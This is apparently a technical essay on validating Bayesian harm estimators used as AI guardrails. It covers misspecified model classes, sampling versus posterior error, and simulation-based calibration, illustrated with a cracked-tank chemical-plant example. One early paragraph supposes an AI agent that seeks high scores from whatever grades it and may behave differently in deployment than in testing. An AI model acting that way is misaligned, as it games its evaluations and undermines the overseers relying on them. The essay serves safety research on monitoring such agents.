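Suppose a control board has 12 relays, each of which either works or is stuck, and the model class contains all 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. If the data come from a simulator that can only make relays stick, the problem is M-closed by construction. Vehtari and Ojanen cite computer simulation as one of the few cases where the M-closed view is literally correct. A real board can also have a loose wire, which the model class leaves out. Clarke and colleagues still count a problem as M-closed if the error from an incomplete list is negligible next to other errors, and repair records can help to show this. The standard has to be stricter for harm, because an unlisted fault behind one repair in 2,000 hardly matters for ordering spare parts but matters a great deal if it starts fires.

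A physics simulator with known simplifications is an M-complete case. Suppose it predicts the stress in a tank wall but treats the steel as uniform and the temperature as constant. Engineers can write down the fuller equations, which might take days to solve for a single tank, and solve them for a few dozen cases. If the fast simulator agrees closely with those solutions, the problem is effectively M-closed for tanks of that kind. The comparison tests only the simplifications that the fuller equations remove, so if both versions assume an intact wall, they can agree about a cracked tank and both be wrong.

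A model of a novel AI agent's behaviour is harder to classify. Its hypotheses might be that the agent follows instructions, or that it seeks high scores from whatever grades it. In one sense a complete description of the agent exists, because the developers have its weights and can run it on any input they choose. Its response to a given input is therefore M-complete at worst. But harm in deployment also depends on inputs nobody has seen yet and on how people and other systems react. Nobody can write down that whole process, so predicting harm is an M-open problem. Clarke and colleagues found in curve-fitting experiments that when a process is too complex for the prediction method, the method often selects the simplest model on the list, and sometimes the most complex one. A harm estimator that selected the simplest model might conclude that the agent will keep behaving as it did in testing.

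The label for the plant with C removed depends on the analyst. The operators take the M-closed view because they wrongly think the cause must be a sensor or a valve. An engineer who suspects a crack and can write down theory C has an M-complete problem. If the operators began to doubt their list but could not think what was missing, their problem would be M-open. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, allow for such differences, noting that one analyst may have formulated a belief model that another has not. The posterior is the same in every case, so it cannot be used to decide which label is right.

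### Questions for placing a new case

Clarke and Yao warn that treating an M-complete problem as M-closed often produces a biased predictor based on a wrong model. An assessor should therefore make the developers argue for the M-closed view instead of granting it by default. These questions help to place a new estimator:

1. What makes the list complete? The design of a simulator can do so, but a long list or a good fit to past data cannot. If an outside specialist can name a plausible cause that is missing, the problem is not strictly M-closed.
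2. Can anyone write down a fuller account and calculate with it, even slowly? If so, the problem is M-complete, and the developers should compare the estimator with that account on cases close to the proposed action. If not, it is M-open.
3. Does the fuller account include causes of harm that the model class omits? If both omit the same cause, their agreement is no evidence that the cause is absent.
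4. How often does the harm occur in the held-out data, and under conditions like those of the proposed action? If it never occurs, a good score mainly reflects how well the estimator predicts uneventful outcomes.
5. How large an error can the decision tolerate? A gap in the list that barely affects average predictions can still be large compared with the guardrail's threshold.

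## Why better sampling cannot repair a model class that lacks the truth

Even a very good sampler cannot make up for a true theory that is missing from the model class. At the chemical plant, when the model class lacks theory C (the cracked wall), even a flawless sampler yields an estimate of 1.2% for a tank that will rupture with probability 0.9.

### Splitting the error

The error in a harm estimate is the estimate minus the probability of harm under the true theory. Subtracting and adding the exact posterior's estimate splits the error in two:

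estimate − truth = (estimate − exact posterior's estimate) + (exact posterior's estimate − truth)

The first bracket is the sampling error and the second is the posterior error. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write Q for the trained Predictor, P_n for the exact posterior given n pieces of data, and P* for the process that generated the data.

At the plant, where the true probability of a rupture is 90%, the errors in percentage points are:

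| Situation | Sampler's estimate | Exact posterior's estimate | Sampling error | Posterior error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C outside the class, perfect sampler | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0 | −88.8 | −88.8 |
| C in the class, sampler never draws it | 1.2% | 19.1% | −17.9 | −70.9 | −88.8 |
| C in the class, perfect sampler | 19.1% | 19.1% | 0 | −70.9 | −70.9 |

More draws, longer training and a better network can reduce the sampling error but not the posterior error, because the prior, the likelihoods and the data determine the exact posterior, and none of these depends on the sampler.

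More data do change the exact posterior, but at the plant they help only if the class includes C. After a second run of readings as informative as the first, the exact estimate with C rises from 19.1% to 76.8%. Without C, the class contains only theories A (the noisy sensor) and B (the sticking valve), and the estimate falls from 1.2% to 1.1%.

A theory missing from the model class can also make the sampler less accurate. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) describes neural posterior estimation, a form of amortized inference that trains a network on data simulated from the model class. If C is outside the class, every simulated run of readings comes from a noisy sensor or a sticking valve. Real readings from a cracked tank may be unlike anything in the training set, and the network's answer may then be far from the exact posterior.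 Better training could remove this extra sampling error, but the posterior error would remain.

### A ceiling on every reweighting

A short proof shows how large the posterior error must be. Suppose the theories in the class give harm probabilities h1, h2 and so on up to hk, and let M be the largest of these. Take any weights w1 to wk that are not negative and add up to one. Then

w1 × h1 + … + wk × hk ≤ w1 × M + … + wk × M = M

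The proof holds for any weights, whether they come from a perfect sampler, a broken one, a different prior on the same theories or a different way of updating on the data.

Without C, the highest harm probability is B's, so M is 2%. The lowest is A's, at 1%. Every estimate that reweights A and B therefore lies between 1% and 2%, at least 88 percentage points below the truth. Because the guardrail's threshold is 5%, the guardrail will approve the pressure increase whatever the readings are.

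An estimator can exceed the ceiling only if it does something other than average over the class. Le and Clarke allow weights that don't sum to one, but the weights on A and B would have to total at least 45 to reach 90%, and the pressure readings give no reason for weights that large. A network can also output a harm probability directly, without sampling any theories, as the Predictor of Bengio and colleagues can. Such a network might happen to answer 30%, but that would be an error relative to the exact posterior, and further training would move the answer back towards 1.2%.

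### Where the exact posterior goes instead

A class without the truth may still contain alarming theories. The ceiling is then high, and the estimate depends on which theories the exact posterior favours. As data accumulate, these are usually the theories closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is another name for the relative entropy in the i.i.d. harm bound. The divergence from the truth P* to a theory T is

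D(P* ‖ T) = the sum, over every possible observation x, of P*(x) × log(P*(x) ÷ T(x))

It is zero if T gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a theory that gives heads a probability of 80%, it is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22 with natural logarithms.

To see why closeness in this sense decides the matter, compare two false theories, T1 and T2. Each observation x adds log(T1(x) ÷ T2(x)) to the log odds of T1 against T2. When x comes from P*, the average addition is

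D(P* ‖ T2) − D(P* ‖ T1)

If T1 is closer to the truth than its rival, each observation raises the log odds of T1 on average, so they grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations. The prior odds contribute only a constant, which enough data will outweigh. Statisticians call the closest member of the class the Kullback–Leibler projection of the truth onto the class.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values. The set can have more than one member, and the posterior need not converge within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the closest members even in classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. Their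 theorem covers i.i.d. data and mainly requires that the prior put enough probability near the closest member and that the class not be too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. The posterior also fails to concentrate near the closest member in some linear regressions, which is one reason for the altered update rules discussed later.

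Bengio and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that their convergence result carries over to a class without the truth if the set of closest theories replaces the true one. The algebra of their i.i.d. harm bound then carries over too, but it bounds the harm probability under the closest theories instead of the true one. Without C, A eventually has the highest posterior, and the cautious theory is at least as pessimistic as A, so the estimate is only guaranteed to be at least 1%.

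Even when the model class lacks the truth, there is a limit to how much worse the estimator can predict than any theory in the class. *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes each theory as an expert whose forecasts earn or lose trust. The average over theories gives any data at least as much probability as a theory's prior times the probability under that theory. Its total loss, measured in log probability, therefore exceeds that of any one theory by at most log(1 ÷ prior), however long the data run. A's prior without C is 0.606, so the estimator's forecasts of the pressure readings never fall more than 0.5 behind A's in total. Demski and Garrabrant warn that relying on a class without the truth for more than this may cause trouble, because its estimates of latent variables, which nobody observes directly, may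 be bad. A crack inside a tank wall is one example of a latent variable.

### Close on the data, far off on harm

The divergence measures only errors in predicting the data. Suppose the plant also logs every hour whether the pressure has drifted upwards, which happens 30% of the time in the cracked tank. The class lacks C, but it contains A and a new theory, D, that corrosion has thinned the wall.

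| Theory | Probability of upward drift | Probability of rupture | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (cracked wall), true but outside the class | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A (noisy sensor) | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| D (thinned wall) | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.082 |

If A and D start out equally probable, the first harm estimate is 35.5%. Each log entry then adds an average of 0.076 to the log odds of A against D, because D is wrong about the drift. After 100 entries, those odds have typically grown by a factor of about 2,000, and the harm estimate has fallen to about 1%, even though D was nearly right about the danger.

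Including harm in the data may not help if the dangerous conditions are rare, because the divergence weights each mistake by how often it arises. Suppose one tank in 10,000 is cracked, and an otherwise perfect theory gives cracked tanks a 1% chance of rupture when the true chance is 90%. That mistake adds about 3.8 to the divergence for each cracked tank, but only 0.00038 when averaged over all tanks. A rival theory could describe cracked tanks perfectly and still lose in the long run because it gives a probability of 51.4% to a routine event that happens at half of all tanks.

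A misspecified model can sometimes still give the right answer. Kleijn and van der Vaart apply their theorem to regression, where the aim is to recover a curve from noisy measurements, and find that an analyst who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the right curve. A harm estimator would likewise be accurate if the closest theory in its model class happened to give the true probability of harm. But harm often depends on extreme values, and a wrong assumption about the noise can badly distort the estimated probability of those values.

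*Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives an example in which half the data come from a normal distribution centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst assumes a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The posterior settles on the correct mean, zero, but the analyst remains certain that the variance is 1 when it is actually 2. If harm means a value beyond 3 in either direction, its true probability is about 2.3%, while the analyst's estimate converges to 0.27%.

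The posterior also does not become suitably vague when the model class is wrong. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) explains that the posterior's credible sets generally have the wrong width, even as statements about the closest parameter value. In the example with two normal distributions, a 95% interval for the mean contains the right value only about 83% of the time, because the analyst underestimates how much the average varies from one dataset to the next.

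### Two wrong coins

The earlier example of a fair coin and two theories in which it is biased can also show how quickly an exact posterior becomes confident. Suppose one theory now gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Each again has a prior of one half, and they are equally far from the truth.

A head is four times as probable under the first theory as under the second, and a tail is four times as probable under the second. Each toss therefore multiplies or divides the odds by four:

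odds of the 0.8 theory against the 0.2 theory = 4^(heads − tails)

Over 100 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 10 gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, in favour of one of two equally wrong theories, so odds that high are not unusual. One of the theories has a posterior above 99% in about 76% of such series, and in 98% of series of 10,000 tosses.

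Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, explains the effect with two theories that put a coin's chance of heads at 0.45 and 0.55. The log odds equal the number of tosses, n, times the average difference in log-likelihood per toss. By chance, that average differs from zero by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so multiplying it by n gives log odds that grow like √n. Giordano adds that the same multiplication lets Bayesian model selection detect very small real differences between theories, so removing it would weaken that ability.

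Suppose harm means eight or more heads in the next ten tosses. Its true probability is 5.5%, but it is 68% under the 0.8 theory and 0.008% under the 0.2 theory. After a long series, the estimate is almost always close to one of these two figures, and which one is a matter of chance. In about half of all series, the estimate is some 700 times too low, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold approves an action that it should block. There is no sampling error, because the posterior can be calculated exactly from the number of heads and tails.

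Before the first toss, the estimator correctly gave the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but the data then moved its estimate away from 50%. Even the initial average was right only for single tosses. It put the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses too high, at 34%, because the estimator assumed the coin was biased one way or the other.

Real theories are rarely wrong to exactly the same degree. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) compared two theories of a fair coin, one putting the probability of heads at 0.42 and the other at 0.6. The 0.42 theory is less wrong and wins given enough tosses. After 1,000 tosses, however, the 0.6 theory had a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and the chance of such a result stays above 1% for any number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. When both theories err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42, the less wrong one dominates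 instead. Yang and Zhu suspect that the same mechanism is a major reason why biologists obtain posteriors near 100% for contradictory evolutionary trees.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a general version of this result for two theories that fit about equally well. They propose computing the posterior on many resampled copies of the data and averaging the results. If the copies are suitably smaller than the original dataset, the weights of two equally wrong theories both tend to one half. For the coin, this would replace the erratic weights with stable ones, but the harm estimate would be 34%, about six times too high, because the class still has no fair coin in it.

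### Crude samplers that happen to be cautious

A crude sampler can give a better result than an accurate one if its errors happen to offset the error in the posterior. With the drift log, a sampler stuck drawing A and D equally often would give 35.5%, and the guardrail would block the action, whereas an accurate sampler would give about 1%, and the guardrail would allow it.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found something similar in image classifiers. They sampled the weights of neural networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, and compared the averaged predictions with those of the single most probable set of weights they could find. Averaging was over 5% more accurate on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single set of weights.

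Their explanation is easiest to see with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black during training. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and an accurate sampler draws them at random from that prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, these random weights pass the noise on through the network. The most probable set of weights has values near zero for those pixels, so the noise has little effect.

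Izmailov and colleagues point out that their model class does contain a reasonable solution, since the single set of weights performs well, so this is not a case of a missing truth. The data left the posterior too spread out. But the example still shows that reducing the sampling error can increase the total error. Their remedy was a new prior, which changes the exact posterior.

Developers can't count on such luck. A sampler stuck on A alone would be just as crude as one stuck between A and D, but its guardrail would approve the action. To know that a sampler errs towards caution in the right cases, developers would need information that the estimator lacks about the harm, and they would do better to build that information into the class or the prior. If the class contains only A and B, no sampler, however lucky, can produce a harm estimate above 2%.

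### Generators that add theories

Some systems generate new theories while running, and one of those theories could be true. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), a language model writes candidate statistical models from a user's informal description of a problem, and the system weights them by how well they predict the data. For one question about the bias of a coin, the language model wrote 1,024 models, of which 983 compiled and could be used for inference.

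If a generator like this proposed the theory that there is a crack at the plant, and the operators gave it a prior of 0.01, the exact estimate would rise from 1.2% to 19.1% and the ceiling from 2% to 90%. This improvement comes from changing the model class, which changes the exact posterior that the sampler targets.

Whether a new theory counts as an addition to the class depends on the prior. C is an addition if the developers' prior covered only sensors and valves. If they had spread their prior over everything the language model could write, C would have had some probability from the start, and its absence from the draws would have been a sampling failure. Developers should state the prior before they look for missing theories, because otherwise they can describe any gap in the class as a sampling problem that more computation will solve. A later section discusses whether the class of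 an open-ended generator includes the truth.

A theory written after the data come in also needs a carefully chosen prior. A language model that has seen the odd pressure readings can write a theory that predicts exactly those readings, and its high likelihood would then be little evidence that the theory is true. A prior that penalises length offers some protection, because a theory that spells out the readings must be long.

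### A richer class with the same sampler

Extending the class does not fix the sampler either. If the operators add C to the class but the network never samples it, the estimate stays at 1.2% and part of the posterior error becomes sampling error.

A larger class can even make the estimate worse, because the sampler has more theories to search. Suppose the developers extend the class to a thousand possible faults and retrain the network with the same amount of computation. If the network still misses C and also stops drawing B, it may draw only A, in which case the estimate falls to 1%.

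## Testing the sampler alone with data simulated from the model

Developers who add theory C (the cracked wall) to the model class still need to find out whether the sampler ever draws it. They can test this with simulated readings, because they choose the theory that generates the readings and can see whether the sampler's draws are consistent with that choice. Real readings don't settle the question, because nobody knows which theory produced them.

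Simulation-based calibration turns this idea into a statistical test. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) developed it from a 2006 method that could wrongly report errors in correct software.

### The procedure

The test ranks theories by some number, and for a harm estimator the natural choice is the harm probability. One round at the chemical plant goes as follows:

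1. Draw a theory from the prior. This is the simulated truth. It is A (the noisy sensor) in 60% of rounds, B (the sticking valve) in 39% and C in 1%.
2. Simulate a run of pressure readings from that theory.
3. Give the readings to the sampler and draw L theories, say 99.
4. Count how many of the 99 have a lower harm probability than the simulated truth. This count is the rank of the truth, and it lies between 0 and 99.

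The developers repeat this many times and plot a histogram of the ranks. If the sampler draws from the exact posterior, every rank is equally likely, so the histogram is flat apart from random noise.

With only three theories, many draws tie with the truth. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to such cases by breaking ties at random. If the truth is B and the sampler draws A 60 times, B 35 times and C 4 times, the rank is a random whole number from 60 to 95.

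### Why exact inference gives uniform ranks

The proof starts from two ways of writing the probability of a theory and a dataset together:

P(theory) × P(data | theory) = P(data) × P(theory | data)

The left side describes the developers' procedure of drawing a theory and then simulating data from it. The right side describes drawing the data first and then a theory from the exact posterior. The two procedures produce any given pair of theory and data with the same probability, so the theory that generated the data is itself a draw from the exact posterior given that data.

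An exact sampler adds L more independent draws from the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes the truth from the other L draws, so when all L + 1 are sorted, the truth has probability 1 ÷ (L + 1) of taking each rank. This holds for every dataset, so it also holds on average over datasets.

### Reading the histogram

The shape of an uneven histogram indicates what is wrong with the draws.

| Shape | Usual meaning |
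|---|---|
| Low in the middle, high at both ends | The draws are too narrow, so the truth often falls outside their range |
| High in the middle, low at both ends | The draws are too spread out |
| Higher towards the top ranks | The draws are too low, so the sampler understates the quantity |
| Higher towards the bottom ranks | The draws are too high |
| Spikes at the two extremes | The draws may be correlated with each other, as in an unthinned Markov chain |

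Talts and colleagues mark the range in which 99% of bar heights should fall if the sampler is correct. They used 100 draws per round, and 10,000 rounds in most of their experiments. In one experiment, the test showed that a fast approximate method gave strongly biased estimates of the slope in a simple linear regression.

Another experiment ran 1,000 rounds with a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. The histogram of ranks looked fine, but a cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. Talts and colleagues considered the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country with a prevalence of 0.1%, because the data would contain too many zeros. A harm estimator may face the same difficulty, since the harms that matter most are often rare.

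### What a pass means

A pass is evidence that the sampler's draws match the exact posterior on average, for data that the model class can produce. The test does not check whether the class contains the truth about the plant. If C is outside the class, step 1 never draws it, so a perfect sampler over A and B passes however many rounds the developers run.

The test therefore isolates inference error, because misspecification cannot make it fail. But as Modrák and colleagues point out, a failure shows only that the simulator, the coded model and the sampling algorithm disagree, not which of them is wrong.

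Another limitation is that a trained network can pass this test and still drift away from the exact posterior on real readings unlike the simulated ones. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026), in *BayesFlow 2*, point out that a converged Markov chain does not have this problem, even if the model is badly wrong. Detecting such drift requires tests on real data, which the next section covers.

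### A sampler that ignores the data

A broken sampler can pass this test. Suppose the plant's sampler doesn't use the readings and always draws from the prior. The simulated truth also comes from the prior, so the truth and the draws again have the same distribution, and the ranks of the harm probability are uniform. But this sampler estimates the harm probability at 2.3% whatever the pressure is.

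Modrák and colleagues showed that the test can catch this fault if the ranked quantity depends on the data as well as the theory. Many statisticians had believed that no version of the test could. Modrák and colleagues recommend ranking the likelihood, the probability that a theory gives to the simulated readings. The true theory usually gives these readings a higher probability than a random theory from the prior does, so the true theory ranks too high and the histogram tilts.

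This test was tried on a model with two unknown means. When the sampler ignored all three data points, the likelihood ranks revealed the fault after a few rounds. When it ignored one of the three, they took about 20 rounds. When it ignored one of 20, the overall likelihood showed little sign of the fault even after 1,000 rounds, but the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed it fairly quickly.

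They also proved that for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will reveal the error. One such quantity is the ratio of the exact posterior to the sampler's own probability, but calculating it requires the exact posterior, which would make the test unnecessary. Without the right quantity, errors on different datasets can cancel, so a sampler that overstates harm on half of all datasets and understates it on the other half might still produce a flat histogram. Modrák and colleagues had to construct such cases carefully and found few that a plausible programming mistake would cause.

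When the class of theories is small, errors have fewer ways to cancel out. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability one third or two thirds, equally likely beforehand, and the data are a single toss. Only the exact posterior and the prior pass the test on the ranks of the coin's bias.

### Rare hypotheses

Suppose the sampler draws A and B in the right proportions but never draws C. In the 99% of rounds where the truth is A or B, it behaves exactly like a perfect sampler for a class without C, so the ranks from those rounds are uniform. In the other 1%, the true harm probability is 0.9 and every draw has 0.01 or 0.02, so the true value gets the top rank, and the only sign of the fault is a top bar that is too high.

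This is easier to see with more rounds. With 10,000 rounds of 100 draws each, the top bar would contain about 198 results instead of the roughly 99 expected in every bar, which is unmistakable. With 1,000 rounds, the top bar would contain about 20 instead of 10, and its count would fall outside the 99% range only about half the time. With 400 rounds grouped into 20 bars, it would contain about 24 instead of 20, a difference too small to notice.

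A short test may not include C. The probability that N rounds contain no case of C is 0.99^N, which is 37% for 100 rounds and 5% for 300. If C needs the ten extra bits from the earlier example, even 10,000 rounds have a 91% chance of containing no case of it. Ranking by likelihood does not help, because the sampler can fail on C only in rounds where C is true.

### Simulating from the hazardous hypothesis on purpose

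The remedy is to stop waiting for the prior to draw C and simulate from it deliberately. Suppose each simulated run has five readings, and each reading shows a spike with probability 0.8 under C and 0.1 under A or B. The exact posterior of C then depends on the number of spikes:

| Spikes in five readings | Probability under C | Exact posterior of C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 90.2% |
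| 3 | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% | below 1% |

An exact sampler would draw C about 74% of the time on average over many runs from a cracked tank, whereas the faulty sampler would never draw it. A few runs would be enough to show this.

The right benchmark is 74%, not 100%. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any single true value. In about a quarter of the runs above, C is true yet the exact posterior gives it a probability of about 20% or less, so a sampler that always drew C in these runs would be wrong.

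In a large model class, the developers can't calculate the exact posterior, but they can still check ratios. The ratio of C's samples to A's should match the ratio of their priors times likelihoods, because the normalizing constant is the same for both and cancels. After four spikes, C should appear about nine times as often as A and B together.

This test only covers hazards that somebody has thought of. Developers can get some idea of how well the sampler finds others by drawing up a varied list of hazardous theories and holding part of it out of training. If the sampler recovers all 60 theories picked at random from the held-out part, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of the held-out theories. This estimate doesn't cover hazards unlike those on the list. If the developers also train the network on the test theories, it may pass without getting any better at finding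 others.

### Calibration given the plant's own readings

The original test averages over every dataset the prior can produce, but the guardrail has to be right about the readings the plant actually has. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, adapted the test to this situation by using the posterior as a new prior. The steps are:

1. Draw a theory from the sampler's posterior given the real readings.
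2. Simulate further readings from that theory.
3. Give the sampler the real and the simulated readings together, and draw again.
4. Rank the theory from step 1 among the new draws.

In one of their case studies, 500 rounds of the original test found no problem with either of two ways of coding a model with 50 groups of five observations each. The new version found clear problems with one coding on one dataset and with the other coding on a second dataset. In a model of lynx and hare populations, by contrast, the original test found a fault that disappeared once the researchers conditioned on historical data. For that model, 500 rounds of the new version took 2.5 hours, while 250 rounds of the original took 6.5 hours.

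A third case study used two trained networks that infer from behaviour and brain recordings how people make decisions. Both networks passed the original test. But one network, given either of two real datasets, was badly miscalibrated for the average time people took to process what they saw.

For a missed hypothesis, though, this version is weaker than the original. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased sampler is very unlikely to remain consistent with itself when it receives more data. A sampler that always leaves out C is an exception. It draws A or B in step 1, so the simulated readings never come from a crack, and in step 3 it draws A and B in the right proportions for a class without C. The ranks are therefore uniform, and running more rounds will not reveal the fault. Säilynoja and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient for trusting the inference.

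Developers can instead reveal the problem by running the original test and keeping only the rounds whose simulated readings closely match the real ones. They don't have to suspect a crack beforehand. By the argument in the proof, the truth in those rounds follows the exact posterior, so it is C about 20% of the time even though C's prior is 1%.

The drawback is that this test needs many rounds. The plant's readings have a total probability of 0.000995, so only about one round in 1,000 matches them, and 100,000 rounds would yield about 100 matches, 20 of them from C. That many rounds may be feasible, because Kühmichel and colleagues note that calibration checks take almost no computation once a network is trained. With long or detailed records, close matches are so rare that the developers have to use similar readings instead, which makes the 20% only approximate. Modrák and colleagues warn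 that splitting the rounds into many subsets leaves few in each and increases the risk of false alarms, but they accept the method when only one kind of data matters.

### Coverage tests

A coverage test checks whether the sampler's 95% credible sets contain the simulated truth in 95% of many simulated datasets. If the sampler never draws C, its sets have the right coverage when the truth is A or B but never contain the truth when it is C. Overall coverage is then 0.99 × 95%, or about 94%. The developers would need about 2,000 simulated datasets for the shortfall to reach two standard errors.

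Wider sets make the fault more obvious. A 99.9% set should miss the truth once in 1,000 rounds, but this sampler's set would miss it about 11 times. Wide sets also matter for the credible-set guardrail, which must keep theories with very small posterior probabilities.

When theories have many parameters, checking each parameter separately can miss errors in how they vary together. Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP) address this problem. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a procedure in which the tester picks a random reference point and draws a ball around it that just reaches the true parameters. Over many rounds, the share of the sampler's draws that fall inside the ball should be uniformly distributed. The method needs only draws, so it works for samplers that cannot output probabilities. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) adds that the test can detect less when the number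 of simulations, draws and reference points is limited. For theories written as text or code, the tester would also have to define a distance between two theories.

Like the original rank test, these tests average over simulated datasets. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of inference, therefore pairs them with a local test that uses a classifier to judge the sampler at one observation. The classifier learns from simulated examples, so it too needs enough examples of C.

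### Upper and lower evidence bounds

Some samplers can report the probability q with which they draw a theory. This allows a different check, based on the divisor in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call it the evidence, and at the plant it is 0.000995. For each theory, take

log(prior × likelihood ÷ q)

If q is the exact posterior, this equals the log evidence no matter which theory it is computed for. Otherwise, its average over the sampler's own draws is a lower bound on the log evidence, and its average over draws from the exact posterior is an upper bound.

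The lower bound is a poor way to detect missing theories. The log evidence at the plant is −6.91, and a sampler that never draws C gives a lower bound of −7.14. The gap is only 0.22, and nobody can detect it without already knowing the evidence. The draws don't look suspicious either, because A and B give the same value, −7.14.

The upper bound is much more sensitive. If the sampler draws C once in 10,000 times, the lower bound hardly changes, but the upper bound is −5.56, which is 1.35 above the log evidence. As q for C approaches zero, the upper bound grows without limit. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a large comparison of samplers, recommends upper bounds for this reason. It also introduces a score for how well the draws cover the separate regions of high probability, but the tester needs to know something about those regions in advance. *Stochastic Variational Inference via Upper Bound* (2019)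 used an upper bound of this kind to train an approximation.

The upper bound requires draws from the exact posterior, which developers usually lack. But when they simulate the data, the simulated truth is one such draw for each dataset. They can evaluate the expression above at the truth in each round and average the results. A theory that is almost never the truth contributes almost nothing to the average, so here too the developers have to simulate from C deliberately.

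### Checking a GFlowNet against a list of every object

A fully trained GFlowNet has learned both the total reward and the right building probabilities. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) calls this state balanced. It allows a more direct check when the space is small.

*Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) notes that researchers consider the true total intractable and train on balance conditions instead. But if the space has only a few thousand objects, developers can list them all, add up the rewards and compare the result with the network's total. This would expose the plant's faulty network, whose total is 0.000795 instead of 0.000995. They can also compare the network's distribution with the true one. Here, the network puts 20% of the probability on the wrong theories, which is C's share.

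Some accuracy measures can hide a missing hypothesis. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) divides the average reward of the network's draws by the average reward under the exact distribution, and caps the score at 100%. At the plant, the exact average is 0.00044. A network that misses C averages 0.00050, because it draws A more often and A has the highest reward, so it scores 100%. The paper also counts the separate high-reward regions the network finds, which could reveal that C is missing if C qualified as one of those regions.

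When the space of theories is too large to list in full, developers can list part of it, such as every theory that the network can build from one partly finished theory. The network's probabilities within that part should be proportional to the rewards, so developers can check them without knowing the total reward across the whole space. They calculate the network's probability for a theory by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of building it. A theory with a high reward and almost no probability is a missed hypothesis. But a small part chosen at random from an enormous space will rarely contain such a theory.

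Success on a small space is also weak evidence that the sampler will succeed on a large one. In a space of 1,024 objects, training can visit every object many times, so the network is unlikely to overlook one. In a space of 10^30 objects, training visits almost none of them.

### A recent benchmark

In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested a network that learns the joint distribution of parameters and data, which lets users answer many kinds of question about a simulator. They used ten standard tasks with 4 to 110 variables and trained the network on 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 simulations. Each task comes with ten reference observations and, for each observation, draws from the true posterior.

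Accuracy was measured by training a classifier to tell the network's draws from the reference draws. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can only guess. With 30,000 simulations, the network was at least as accurate as neural posterior estimation, the standard specialised method, on nine of the ten tasks. A network took less than ten minutes to train and could then produce 10,000 draws in about two seconds.

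Nautival and colleagues also checked coverage on 1,000 new simulated cases per task. The posterior's coverage was close to correct on eight tasks. The posterior was slightly overconfident on a ninth and clearly overconfident on the tenth, where much of the data is uninformative.

The accuracy test would detect the plant's fault if somebody had reference draws for the pressure readings. The best classifier would score about 0.60, because a fifth of the reference draws would be C and none of the sampler's would. The coverage check would be less reliable, since 1,000 simulated cases would include only about ten cracked tanks.

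## Telling the two failures apart on real data

Suppose the plant's estimator gives a 1.2% chance of rupture for the real pressure readings, and an engineer suspects that it has overlooked something. Simulation-based calibration can't settle this, because a sampler can pass it even when the model class lacks the true explanation. The engineer has to test the estimator on the readings themselves. They can sensibly start by scoring a specific suspected explanation, then run a slower sampler on the same model, and then check whether the model's best theories produce readings like the real ones.

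### Injecting a candidate theory

For the injection test, the engineer writes down theory C (the cracked wall) and uses the scoring code to compute its prior times its likelihood on the real readings. C scores 0.0002 and theory A (the noisy sensor) scores 0.0006, so a correct sampler draws C about once for every three draws of A. If 1,000 draws include about 755 of A and none of C, the failure is in the sampler.

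If the class cannot express C, or gives it a prior of zero, the fault lies in the model. The same is true if the software can store C but cannot score it, for instance because its simulator treats every tank wall as intact. If the simulator can produce cracked tanks but has no formula for the likelihood, the engineer can still estimate the likelihood by running the simulator 10,000 times with a crack and counting the runs that match the real readings, which should number about 200.

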